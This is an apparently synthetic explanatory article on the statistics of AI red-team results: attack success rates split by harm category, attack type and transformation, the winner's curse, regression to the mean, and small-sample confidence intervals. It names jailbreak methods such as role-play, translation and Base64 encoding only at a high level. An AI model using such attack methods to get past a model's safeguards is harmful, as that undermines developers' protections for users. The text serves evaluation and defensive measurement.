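# Estimating attack success rates when red-team results are split into small cells

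## How red-team results are split into cells, and why many cells hold few trials

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. With AI language models, it mostly means writing prompts that try to draw out behaviour the developer has trained the model to avoid, such as help with fraud, weapons or harassment. For a long time, red teams produced collections of examples. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a shift towards numbers, chiefly the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counts as having worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 use ASR to evaluate harm.

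A single attack success rate for a whole model is not much use to the person who has to fix it, so red teams split their results by the kind of harm requested, the method of attack, and the form of the prompt. Each split leaves fewer trials in each cell, and past some point the measured rates mostly reflect chance.

### From request to verdict

Take a harmless case. A tester wants to know whether a model will write misinformation, and starts from a plain request for a fake news headline about a car company. That request is the base prompt, and misinformation is its harm category. Asked straight out, the model may refuse, so the tester picks an attack type, meaning a method for getting past the refusal. Here it is role-play: the model is to answer as the editor of a gossip paper. The tester can also change the form of the prompt and leave its meaning alone, by translating it into Zulu, say,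 or by writing it in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. This is a transformation, and it can go on top of any attack type. (Usage varies. Chouldechova and colleagues call every change to the base prompt a transformation, role-play included.)

A trial consists of one finished prompt sent to the model, one response, and one verdict from a judge on whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model.

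It can be unclear whether an attack succeeded. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the tester wants fake news, and the model answers with a joke headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is untrue. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases finds none and records a success, while a human reader may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone. Every count of successes therefore includes any errors in the judge's verdicts.

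*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source testing tool from Tencent that records the original prompt, the transformed prompt, the response and the verdict for each attempt. Testers can sort such records into cells if they also label each one with its harm category, attack type and transformation. A cell is one combination of these three labels, such as misinformation, role-play and translation into Zulu.

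If $s$ of a cell's $n$ trials succeeded, its observed ASR is $s/n$. Its true rate, $p$, is the share that would succeed if the tester could keep drawing trials in the same way forever, so it can never be observed directly. Chouldechova and colleagues insist on this distinction because people who compare two ASRs nearly always want to draw conclusions about the true rates, and the observed ones are only evidence about them. For example, a cell with five trials and a true rate of 30% will show three or more successes, an observed ASR of at least 60%, about one time in six.

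The ASR also depends on what the denominator counts. Many researchers let an attack try several times and count the request as a successful attack if any try works, so their ASR is a share of requests, not responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that the two rates can differ widely. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 1\%$ and 90 attempts, that chance is about 60%, even though each attempt is no more effective than before. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates because its automated attacker deliberately explores many approaches that fail. In several domains, single attempts rarely succeeded, but the search could find a successful attack in most scenarios.

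### Dividing the trials

Suppose a team tests every combination of 12 harm categories, 8 attack types and 6 transformations, which makes 12 × 8 × 6 = 576 cells. If the team spreads 3,000 trials evenly, each cell gets about five. With five trials, a cell's measured success rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and changing one verdict moves that rate by 20 points. If the team splits the same 3,000 trials between two models, it has 1,152 cells with two or three trials each.

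The usual measure of how far an observed rate tends to stray from the true one is the binomial standard error. For $n$ independent trials with the same chance of success $p$ it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true rate of 20% and five trials, the typical error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 5) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points, which is almost as large as the rate itself. The table below shows the same calculation for coarser ways of splitting the same 3,000 trials.

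| Breakdown | Cells | Trials in each | Standard error at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3,000 | 0.7 points |
| Harm category | 12 | 250 | 2.5 points |
| Attack type × transformation | 48 | about 63 | 5 points |
| Harm category × attack type | 96 | about 31 | 7 points |
| All three | 576 | about 5 | 18 points |

The one-way breakdown has enough trials in each category for reasonably precise estimates, but crossing the categories leaves many cells with too few. Fixing this would take many more trials, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials $n$, so halving it takes four times as many. To reach a standard error of five percentage points in each of the 576 cells, the team would need 64 trials per cell, or 36,864 in all.

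Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes the trials are independent, but ten trials built from one base prompt are not fully independent. In practice, people also have to substitute the observed rate for the unknown $p$, which gives an error of exactly zero for a cell with no successes. Better intervals exist for such counts.

Trials are also seldom spread evenly across cells. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), participants chose their own methods, and 696 dialogues, 51% of the total, used impersonation and fictional scenarios, which the paper groups as one family of attacks. In *SIR* (2026), Xiong, Chen and colleagues attacked AI agents that operate a computer, using 50 test cases in seven categories. File deletion had 14 cases and artifact planting had 2. Service disruption had the highest success rate, 100% on one model and 75%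 on two others, but had only four cases. Xiong, Chen and colleagues note that one changed outcome shifts the success rate in their smallest categories by 25 to 50 percentage points.

A percentage can hide how few trials a cell holds. *AMT-X* (2026) lists a success rate of 83.3% for indiscriminate weapons and 100% for six other harm categories. The 83.3% comes from one request that succeeded on five of six models, so it is weak evidence that the models defend better against weapons requests. The paper cautions that this is a signal from a single goal and would need several goals to confirm.

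### Two published breakdowns

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a testing agent from the security company Dreadnode and a dashboard with most of the usual views. Bar charts show the attack success rate by attack type and by transformation. One heatmap crosses harm category with attack type, and another, which the paper calls its most granular diagnostic view, crosses attack type with transformation. According to the paper, a fully red row in this second heatmap marks a transformation the model cannot defend against under any attack, and a fully red column marks an attack that works with every transformation.

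Their worked case is Llama Scout, a model from Meta, tested with 68 harmful requests. There are three attack types and five transformations (counting no transformation as one), so the second heatmap has 15 cells. They report totals of 674 attacks and 7,727 trials, but no count for each cell. An "attack" here is a whole search, averaging about 11 trials. An even split would put about 45 attacks in each cell. Trying every request with every combination would have taken 68 × 15 = 1,020 attacks, so some requests must have missed some combinations, and the totals don't show which.

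With 45 trials and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one. If the same trials are divided among ten harm categories, each cell has only four or five, too few to make that distinction reliably.

Some of the finer comparisons are unreliable even without that cut. Base64 attacks succeeded 75% of the time and untransformed ones 80%, and the authors take the Base64 figure as a sign that the model has some robustness to encoding. But each rate comes from about 135 attacks, so the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, as large as the difference itself. The headline ASR of 85% is also puzzling. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, yet the same summary lists only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes. About 150 of the findings would then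 have to come from attacks listed as refusals.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from a consortium that publishes shared AI benchmarks, has a more regular design. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected 264 base prompts, 24 for each of 11 harm categories. They sent each prompt unaltered to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to get a baseline, and then sent attacked versions of each. They implemented twelve attacks but report eleven, having dropped one because of a limitation in their automated judge. The attack categories include both role-play and encoding, so the benchmark combines on one axis what other teams split into attack type and transformation.

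It is not entirely clear whether Maple and colleagues applied every attack to every prompt. They do not publish which attacks they applied to which prompts, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to the test. When an attack produced an invalid prompt, they substituted one from a different attack in the same category. But they describe an evaluation for each combination of prompt, attack and system, and their published percentages match that design to within a few responses. That would give 24 × 11 × 8 = 2,112 attacked responses per harm category.

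On this reading, a cell made of one harm category, one attack and one system holds 24 trials, one per base prompt. At the benchmark's overall rate under attack, such a cell has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Pooling the eight systems gives 192 trials and a standard error of just under 3 points, assuming the trials are independent. The real error is probably larger, since the same 24 requests are used for all eight systems.

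Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 points. By harm category, the change ranged from a decrease of 2.64 points for sexual content to an increase of 15.11 points for violent crimes.

The evidence for the top of that range is much stronger than for the bottom. Each baseline comes from 24 × 8 = 192 responses. For violent crimes, three of the 192 were unsafe (1.56%), compared with one in six under attack, and sampling error is far too small to explain that increase. For sexual content, 39 of the 192 were unsafe (20.31%). The standard error of that baseline is about 2.9 points, which is larger than the negative gap, so the minus sign may well be due to chance.

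Maple and colleagues warn that their base prompts are few and not a random sample. They kept prompts that at least two of twelve screening systems had answered unsafely, ranked those by how many systems had answered safely, and picked 24 by hand from the top 75 in each category. They also warn that a category with a high baseline has less room to rise, and that the judge's error rate remains above their target. They advise readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise, and they will not publish results for single systems by harm category until they can give margins of error that cover both the judge and the sampling.

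### Why anyone wants the fine view

A team that reports only the overall rate out of caution would miss a cell where every attack succeeds, and an attacker who found that combination would need no other. In the 576-cell example, such a cell adds only 1/576, or less than 0.2 percentage points, to the overall ASR. That is about a quarter of the standard error of the average over all 3,000 trials.

Real averages also hide large differences between attack types. The MLCommons average is 18.65%, but the rate is 35.7% for role-play and template attacks and between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text. A developer who has only the average cannot tell which of these to train against, so Dheekonda and colleagues provide a breakdown by attack type.

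People want numbers for cells with hardly any data, and they disagree about how to get them. The simplest proposal is to report each cell separately, with its count and an interval wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. Advocates of partial pooling would estimate each cell from its own trials and those of similar cells, giving the similar cells more weight when the cell itself has little data. Statisticians who worry about false findings want to limit how many of the cells flagged as weak are false alarms, because hundreds of tests are run at once. Many security testers think the rates don't matter, because one success already proves that a vulnerability exists. Some measurement researchers would postpone all of this until the prompts, the counting rules and the judge measure what they are supposed to measure.

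## How chance in small cells misleads safety priorities

Suppose a team runs ten trials in each of 60 cells, and attacks on the model have a true success rate of 15% in every cell. Assume too that the trials are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. The breakdown then has no real differences between cells to reveal, and the best summary of all 600 trials is a single rate, 15%.

The team doesn't know this. It sees 60 observed rates, and the chance that a given cell shows $s$ successes is

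$$P(s) = \binom{10}{s}\,0.15^{s}\,0.85^{10-s}$$

which gives the following picture on average.

| Observed ASR | Chance for one cell | Expected number of cells out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.7% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 34.7% | 20.8 |
| 20% | 27.6% | 16.6 |
| 30% | 13.0% | 7.8 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 2.4 |
| 50% or more | 1.0% | 0.6 |

About 12 cells look perfectly safe and about three show 40% or more. Five successes in ten would be a surprise in a cell picked beforehand, since it has only a 1% chance of showing that many. But there are 60 cells, and the chance that at least one of them gets there is $1-(1-0.0099)^{60}$, or about 45%. (Corrections for running many tests at once have their own section below.)

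On a heatmap, chance differences between small cells can look like a real pattern. A few squares are dark red, a dozen are blank, and someone on the team can probably think of a reason why role-play should work so well for fraud and so badly for harassment. If the team ranks the cells and works down the list, it will spend its time on apparent weak spots and skip apparently safe areas, though both are due to chance.

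### The highest observed rate is too high

In the 60-cell example, the top cell shows an average rate of 45%, three times its true rate. Statisticians call this the selection bias of the maximum, or the winner's curse. A cell's observed rate is an unbiased estimate as long as nobody has chosen the cell for its result. The top cell's rate is biased upward because the team picked the cell for its high rate, which can be due to luck. In this example, luck is the only reason the top cell ranks above the others.

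The bias in the highest observed rate grows with the number of cells. With ten trials per cell and a true rate of 15% in every cell, the highest observed rate averages 21% with two cells, 34% with ten, 45% with 60 and 56% with 576. So a team that splits its results into more cells will, on average, report a higher worst-cell rate for the same model. Running more trials per cell reduces the bias. With 100 trials per cell, the highest rate among 60 cells averages 24%.

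Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in experiments where a company tries several versions of something and adopts the best performer. The general proof is short. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest observed rate is at least as large as the highest true rate. They also separate two errors that are easy to run together. In red-team terms, the selective winner's curse is the gap between the top cell's observed rate and that cell's own true rate. The global winner's curse is the gap between the observed rate and the highest true rate anywhere in the table. The two are linked by an identity:

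$$\text{selective curse} - \text{global curse} = \text{regret}$$

Regret is how much weaker the truly weakest cell is than the one the team chose to fix. In the 60-cell example, regret is zero because all the cells are equally weak, while both curses average 30 points. The team's estimate is badly wrong, but no other cell would have been a better target.

Chance can also mislead when cells have different true rates. If two cells have true attack success rates of 15% and 25% and each gets ten trials, the safer one looks worse about one time in five, and the two tie about as often. In a table with many cells, chance can hide even a large difference. If one of 60 cells has a true rate of 50% and the rest have 15%, again with ten trials each, the 50% cell has the highest observed rate, with no ties, only about half the time.

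Berman and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated experiments for each of many settings, mostly with two options and 20 to 100 observations in total. The bias was largest with small samples, noisy outcomes and nearly tied options, conditions typical of a sparse red-team table. It was small when one option was far ahead, and they recommend using the raw estimate without correction at a gap equivalent to 15% against 50%. They also ran simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, like those of attack trials, and the methods ranked almost the same on bias.

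One remedy is sample splitting, which uses half the data to pick the cell with the highest attack success rate and the other half to estimate that rate. This removes the selection bias because luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. However, the choice is wrong more often because it uses only half the data. A red team can usually do better by choosing with all its trials and then running new ones in the chosen cell, since retesting one cell takes little effort.

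### When fresh data do not help

New trials remove the bias only if the estimate made from them is itself unbiased. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove that the estimation model can also cause a winner's curse, and that this curse can be arbitrarily large even when the data are split.

The simplest example has no noise. The outcome rises in a straight line as a dose goes from 0 to, say, 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well nearly everywhere, so its average error is tiny, but it predicts the best outcome at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is zero. A second batch of data gives the same line and the same mistake. In another example, the model has the right form, but the analyst has regularized it, shrinking its coefficients towards zero to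 keep them stable. This can also leave a consistent error where there are few data, which is where a search for the best option tends to end up.

They then simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise expected employment. The usual methods, which use a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under another assignment, still reported gains of around 60%. They also identified 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimate a model, use it to optimize a decision and report the improvement. Of these, 53 evaluated the result in this way.

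How much of this applies to red teaming depends on how the rates are estimated. A raw cell rate is a plain average, and Bastani and colleagues accept that the standard corrections work for a finite list of options measured by plain averages. Their warning applies to a team that fits a model to its cells, picks the worst cell by the model's estimate, and then reports that estimate as the cell's rate, perhaps after refitting the model on new data. The success rate in new trials of that cell would be a better check. New trials still won't correct for a judge that consistently mistakes one kind of response for a success, because it will make the same mistake on the new responses.

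### A published maximum

Some published maxima are reliable. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents C-SafeQA, a Chinese-language safety benchmark, and tests four models on it. For each of seven risk categories, the paper lists the most vulnerable model and its rate of unsafe responses under attack. Kimi-K2.5 is the most vulnerable in six categories, with rates from 27.16% to 36.18%. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the most vulnerable in the seventh, sexual and vulgar content, with a rate of 32.11%. Each figure is the highest of four observed rates, so each is biased upwards in principle.

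In practice the bias is small. Every model answered 8,877 transformed queries, an average of about 1,270 per category. At a rate of 30%, the standard error for a category of that size is about 1.3 percentage points. Even if all four models had the same true rate, the highest of their observed rates would overstate it by only about 1.3 points. Their true rates clearly differ, since the unsafe rates over all the transformed queries were 30.05% for Kimi, 24.87% for DeepSeek, 13.65% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 11.68% for Qwen3.5.

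There are two reasons to be a bit less confident than that. First, the categories may differ in size. The dataset card for SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA* gives record counts for each model but not for each category, so the category with the highest figure in the table, "Other" at 36.18%, could be small. Second, the queries are related. They come from 269 risk points, each of which produced 33 transformed queries, so an average category covers only about 38 separate risks. This hardly matters for a claim about these particular queries. But the uncertainty in a claim about, say, violent content in general is larger than 1.3 points, and it would be over 7 if all 33 queries from a risk point always succeeded or failed together.

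The ranking of the categories is less reliable than the ranking of the models. "Other" has the highest mean unsafe rate, at 23.59%, and sexual and vulgar content has the second highest, at 23.03%. Sampling error alone could easily produce a gap of this size between categories of average size.

Splitting the seven categories further by the benchmark's 21 transformations would bring the problem back in full, because it gives 147 cells per model, with about 38 queries in some and 77 in others. If the true rate were 20% in every cell, the highest observed rate would still be around 35%. The untransformed queries are also few, at about 77 per category, and Qwen3.5 gave only five unsafe responses to all 538. Five responses are too few to show which of the seven categories is its weakest, and Yang and colleagues base their category table on the transformed queries alone.

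### A useless patch that seems to work

In the 60-cell example, the team picks the three worst cells, which on average show about 12 successes in 30 trials combined, or 40%. It spends a week on a patch that does nothing, then runs another 30 trials in the same cells. Because the true rate was 15% all along, it gets four or five successes, and the rate seems to have dropped by 25 points.

This is regression to the mean, which happens because extreme results are partly luck and the luck doesn't repeat. A significance test doesn't account for this. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 12 out of 30 against 4 out of 30, but the team chose the cells for their first result, which violates the test's assumptions.

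The reverse happens in the cells with the lowest observed rates. If the team also retests the 12 cells that showed 0%, it should expect about 18 successes in 120 trials. It may well conclude that the patch fixed three weak spots and created new ones elsewhere.

People in other fields have long made this mistake. In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) mentions Horace Secrist's book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, one of several works in which economists gave economic explanations for what was only regression to the mean. He also mentions the "sophomore slump" in sport, the bad season that tends to follow an especially good one. Kelley's equation corrects the mistake by taking the best estimate of a true value to be the observed value moved part of the way towards its group's average.

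How far to move a cell's observed rate toward the overall average depends on how much the cells' true rates differ. In the 60-cell example, it should move all the way. Suppose instead that true rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A cell with a 50% success rate on ten trials then has a true rate of about 31% on average. That is still a real weak spot that deserves attention. But even without a patch, the expected rate on the next test is about 19 points lower, and a team that compares results before and after patching would credit that whole drop to its patch.

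Evaluators can avoid this by running new trials on both the patched and the unpatched model, in the same cells and with the same prompts. The old results were used to pick the cells, so they shouldn't also serve as the baseline.

### Small cells at both ends of the ranking

When cells have different numbers of trials, chance tends to put the small ones at the top and bottom of the ranking, where they get noticed. At a true rate of 15%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with five trials and 3.6 points with 100. Suppose 30 cells have five trials each and another 30 have 100 each, all with that true rate. About 13 of the small cells will show 0%, and about five will show 40% or more. The large cells will nearly all lie between 8% and 22%. Small cells will therefore fill about the top five places and the bottom 13, and a reader could conclude that rarely tested attacks are either harmless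 or especially dangerous.

Epidemiologists know this pattern from maps of disease. Wainer describes a map of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The tenth of counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West. So are the tenth with the highest rates, often right next door, which means that clean air and fresh food don't explain the low rates. Counties in both groups have small populations. In a county of 100 people, no deaths gives one of the lowest rates in the country and a single death gives one of the highest.

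Schools show the same pattern, and there it may have cost a lot of money. Small schools are over-represented among the best performers, and in the late 1990s the Gates Foundation began to support them on a large scale. (Its education grants, not all for small schools, came to about $1.7 billion by 2001.) Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at fifth-grade scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the top 50 schools were among the smallest 3%, where an even spread would have put one or two, but so were nine of the bottom 50. Overall, size and score were unrelated, and among older students the larger schools did better. North Carolina paid awards to the schools that improved most. The smallest tenth of schools won top honours 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1%, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005). The worst results also came from the smallest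 schools.

It would be natural to fix the map by adjusting the small counties, but that brings in a different error. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, worked out how likely a place is to be highlighted as extreme when size has nothing to do with its true value. Let the true values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, let single measurements have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the map highlight every county above a cut-off $c$. A county with $n$ measurements is highlighted with probability

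$$\Phi\!\left[\frac{\mu-c}{\tau}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}\right)^{-1/2}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For any cut-off above the mean, this falls as $n$ grows, so small samples are highlighted too often. If the map shows shrunken estimates instead, which pull each county towards the overall mean by more when it has fewer data, the exponent changes from $-1/2$ to $+1/2$ and the bias runs the other way.

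They illustrate this with a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, that measured between 1 and 261 homes per county. With the cut-off set to highlight a tenth of counties, the formula gives a county with one measured home about a 20% chance of being highlighted on the raw map and a county with 100 homes about 7%. On the shrunken map, the chances are about 2% and 13%. In a second simulation, of cancer rates, the average county had 80,000 people. The counties highlighted for high raw rates averaged 16,000 people, and those highlighted for high shrunken rates averaged 190,000. Highlighting counties by statistical significance also favours large ones.

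A heatmap of attack success rates can mislead whether it shows raw or shrunken rates. With raw rates, many sparsely tested cells look extreme. With shrunken rates, those cells look average, which a reader can easily take as evidence that nothing is wrong there. Gelman and Price know of no fully satisfactory way to draw a single map for general use, though they suggest showing the uncertainty next to the estimates. Shrinkage usually gives more accurate estimates of individual cells, but a list of the highest shrunken estimates will tend to leave out weak cells that have had little testing.

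The comparison with counties is limited because Gelman and Price assume that sample size is unrelated to the true value, but red teamers who choose their own attacks tend to return to what works. A cell may be small because the first few attempts failed, in which case its size is some evidence that its success rate is low.

Hospital and school league tables raised similar worries in the 1990s. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) argued that such comparisons need to account for statistical uncertainty and use a proper baseline, since institutions take in different pupils or patients. Red-team cells also differ in how difficult their base prompts are. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter warned that small institutions may be unfairly penalised or credited, and that ranks are extremely unreliable.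 The same problem arises when choosing which red-team cells to act on.

### Cells that nobody tests again

Teams tend to correct mistakes at the top of the ranking because they run more trials on the cells that look worst, and the rates come down. They may draw the wrong conclusion about why the rates fell, but the estimates still improve.

An underestimated success rate can go uncorrected indefinitely. A team with a limited budget has reason to drop the 12 cells that showed 0% and run those trials elsewhere. The dropped cells then produce no new results, so their recorded rate stays at 0%, even though an attacker who makes ten attempts in any one of them has an 80% chance of at least one success.

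Fewer trials make this much worse. In the earlier design with 576 cells and five trials in each, a uniform true rate of 15% would leave about 256 cells at 0%, and dropping them would remove nearly half the table from later testing. Cells that really are weaker than average can also be dropped. A cell with a true rate of 30% has a 17% chance of showing no successes in five trials, against 3% in ten. Keeping a small share of each round's trials for cells with no successes so far would let testers eventually catch such errors. The intervals in the next section give the highest plausible true rate for a cell with no successes.

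## The case for reporting each cell on its own

The simplest way to handle sparse cells is to report each one separately. For each cell, the team gives the number of successes, the number of trials, and an interval of true rates that fit those results. Results in one cell don't change the numbers for another.

The argument for reporting each cell on its own is that a cell's own trials are the only direct evidence about it. Suppose role-play in Zulu succeeded on three of ten fraud requests. Results for role-play in French are evidence about that cell only if the two cells are alike, and the red team is partly trying to find out whether they are. If the model had a lot of safety training in French and little in Zulu, an estimate that uses the French results will make the Zulu cell look safer than it is.

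Separate reporting also makes results easy to check and reuse. Anyone can recompute a cell's interval from its number of successes and attempts. Readers who prefer pooled estimates can compute them from the published counts, but they can't recover the counts from pooled estimates alone. Readers can also see from a wide interval that a rate such as 30% is based on little data, which they couldn't tell from the rate alone.

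All this depends on having an interval that works for small counts, and the one most people learn first doesn't.

### Why the textbook interval fails

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should produce a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Statisticians call the share it actually achieves its coverage. The textbook version, the Wald interval, takes the observed rate $\hat p = s/n$ and adds and subtracts about two standard errors:

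$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many trials follow a bell curve. With only ten trials and a low success rate, the distribution is lopsided. The formula also estimates the error from the observed rate, so an unlucky sample distorts the width of the interval as well as its position. With no successes, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. In the earlier example of 60 cells with ten trials each and a true rate of 15% everywhere, about 12 cells would get that interval. Overall, the Wald interval would contain the true rate only 79% of the time.

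Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It keeps every candidate rate $p$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate instead of the observed rate. Solving the resulting quadratic gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For three successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Agresti and Coull's shortcut, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula, gives 11% to 61%.

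The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate at which $s$ or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which $s$ or fewer would have that chance. Its coverage is at least 95% for any number of trials and any true rate, but this guarantee makes the interval wider.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) distribution for the unknown rate, which has about the influence of one extra trial split evenly between success and failure. The data turn this into a Beta($s$ + ½, $n - s$ + ½) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. (With no successes, the usual convention sets the lower limit to zero.)

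| Interval | 3 successes in 10 | 0 successes in 10 | Coverage with 10 trials and a true rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2% to 58% | 0% to 0% | 79% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 0% to 28% | 95% |
| Jeffreys | 9% to 61% | 0% to 22% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% | 99% |

These intervals use no data from other cells, but they do pull each estimate toward 50%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, notes that the midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%. With ten trials, the 50% gets a weight of 28%, so the midpoint for three successes in ten is 36%. The pull follows the same rule in every cell and weakens as trials accumulate. It matters less than the assumption that the trials are independent.

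### Tests of the intervals

In *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples but object to its use on small, specialized ones. They show that it usually produces error bars that are far too narrow on these small benchmarks, and they recommend Bayesian and frequentist alternatives.

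In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared interval methods in simulations and built the results into evalstats, an open-source toolkit. For pass/fail data, the simulations used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%. With 15 trials, the Wald interval contained the true rate 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and 99% for Clopper-Pearson. Even with 100 trials, the Wald interval contained it only 91% of the time, which is consistent with the warning from Bowyer and colleagues.

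The 69% coverage is partly due to the rates Arawjo chose. Seven of the 12 are within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the Wald interval performs worst. In samples of 15 trials from real benchmark results, the interval's coverage was 85%. But red-team cells often have rates near zero, so the 69% figure may be more relevant here.

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, did no better than the Wald interval on small pass/fail samples. This makes sense because resampling ten failures can only produce failures. Arawjo strongly advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 trials.

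The choice among the other three matters much less. Jeffreys scored slightly better than the others on width and accuracy combined, but Arawjo recommends Wilson because the toolkit is otherwise frequentist. In the worst setting, coverage fell to 91% for Wilson and 89% for Jeffreys but stayed at 95% for Clopper-Pearson. Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average. A team that wants guaranteed coverage, say to support a claim that a cell is safe, should probably accept the extra width.

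### Cells with no successes

When a cell has no successes, the useful question is how high its true rate could still be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of ten trials succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%. The table gives 31% because its two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error probability on each side. The "rule of three" approximates the one-sided bound as $3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives 30% for ten trials and is almost exact for 100. For five trials it is too crude to use, giving 60% when the exact bound is 45%.

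A cell with no successes in ten trials could easily have a true rate of 15% or 20%. To bring the one-sided 95% upper bound down to 10% or less, a team needs 29 failed attacks in a row. It needs 59 for a bound of 5% and 299 for 1%. A blank square on a heatmap could represent any of these results because it doesn't show the number of trials.

### What precision costs

Properly calculated intervals for small cells are often too wide to guide a decision. A range of 11% to 60% includes both rates that need no special attention and rates that should delay a release. People who favour separate reporting can answer that this is all that can be learned from ten trials, and that a team wanting to know more should run more.

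That can take a lot of trials. For a cell with a true rate of 20%, a 95% interval of five points either side needs about 245 trials, going by Anglin's figures for the Agresti-Coull method (which are for 80%, but the calculation is symmetric). Comparing two cells is also expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with the usual 5% test, each cell needs about

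$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For 10% against 20%, this comes to about 200 per cell. The earlier design with 576 cells would need some 115,000 trials, 38 times its budget of 3,000. Large differences are much cheaper to find, and 15% against 50% takes about 24 trials per cell.

Using the same prompts on both sides of a comparison can reduce the number of trials needed. Xiong and colleagues ran their attack and a rival method on the same 50 cases against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their attack succeeded on 28% of cases (Wilson interval 17.5% to 41.7%) and the rival on 14% (7.0% to 26.2%). In seven cases only their attack succeeded, and in none did only the rival succeed. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a split that lopsided would be about 1.6%, the same as seven coin tosses all landing the same way. This suggests a difference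 between the methods, even though many readers would take the overlapping intervals to mean that there is no clear one. A team that runs fresh trials on a patched and an unpatched model, as suggested earlier, can compare them the same way.

### New prompts and repeated samples

The easiest way to get 100 trials in a cell is to take ten prompts and sample ten responses to each. The formulas so far assume independent trials, and these are not independent. If a prompt works once, it will probably work again, so a second response to it is less informative than the first response to a new prompt.

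Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With $m$ samples per prompt, the variance of the cell's rate is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between samples of the same prompt, or equivalently the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten samples per prompt give a design effect of 5.5, and the 100 responses are worth 100/5.5, or about 18 independent trials. At an observed rate of 30%, the Wilson interval widens from 22–40% to 14–53%. Ten prompts sampled once each would have given 11–60%, so the other 90 responses bought very little.

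Sampling each prompt more times hardly helps. As $m$ grows, the effective number of trials from $k$ prompts approaches $k/\rho$, so ten prompts with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 give at most 20 effective trials. Sampling 100 different prompts once each gives 100, if the prompts are independent draws.

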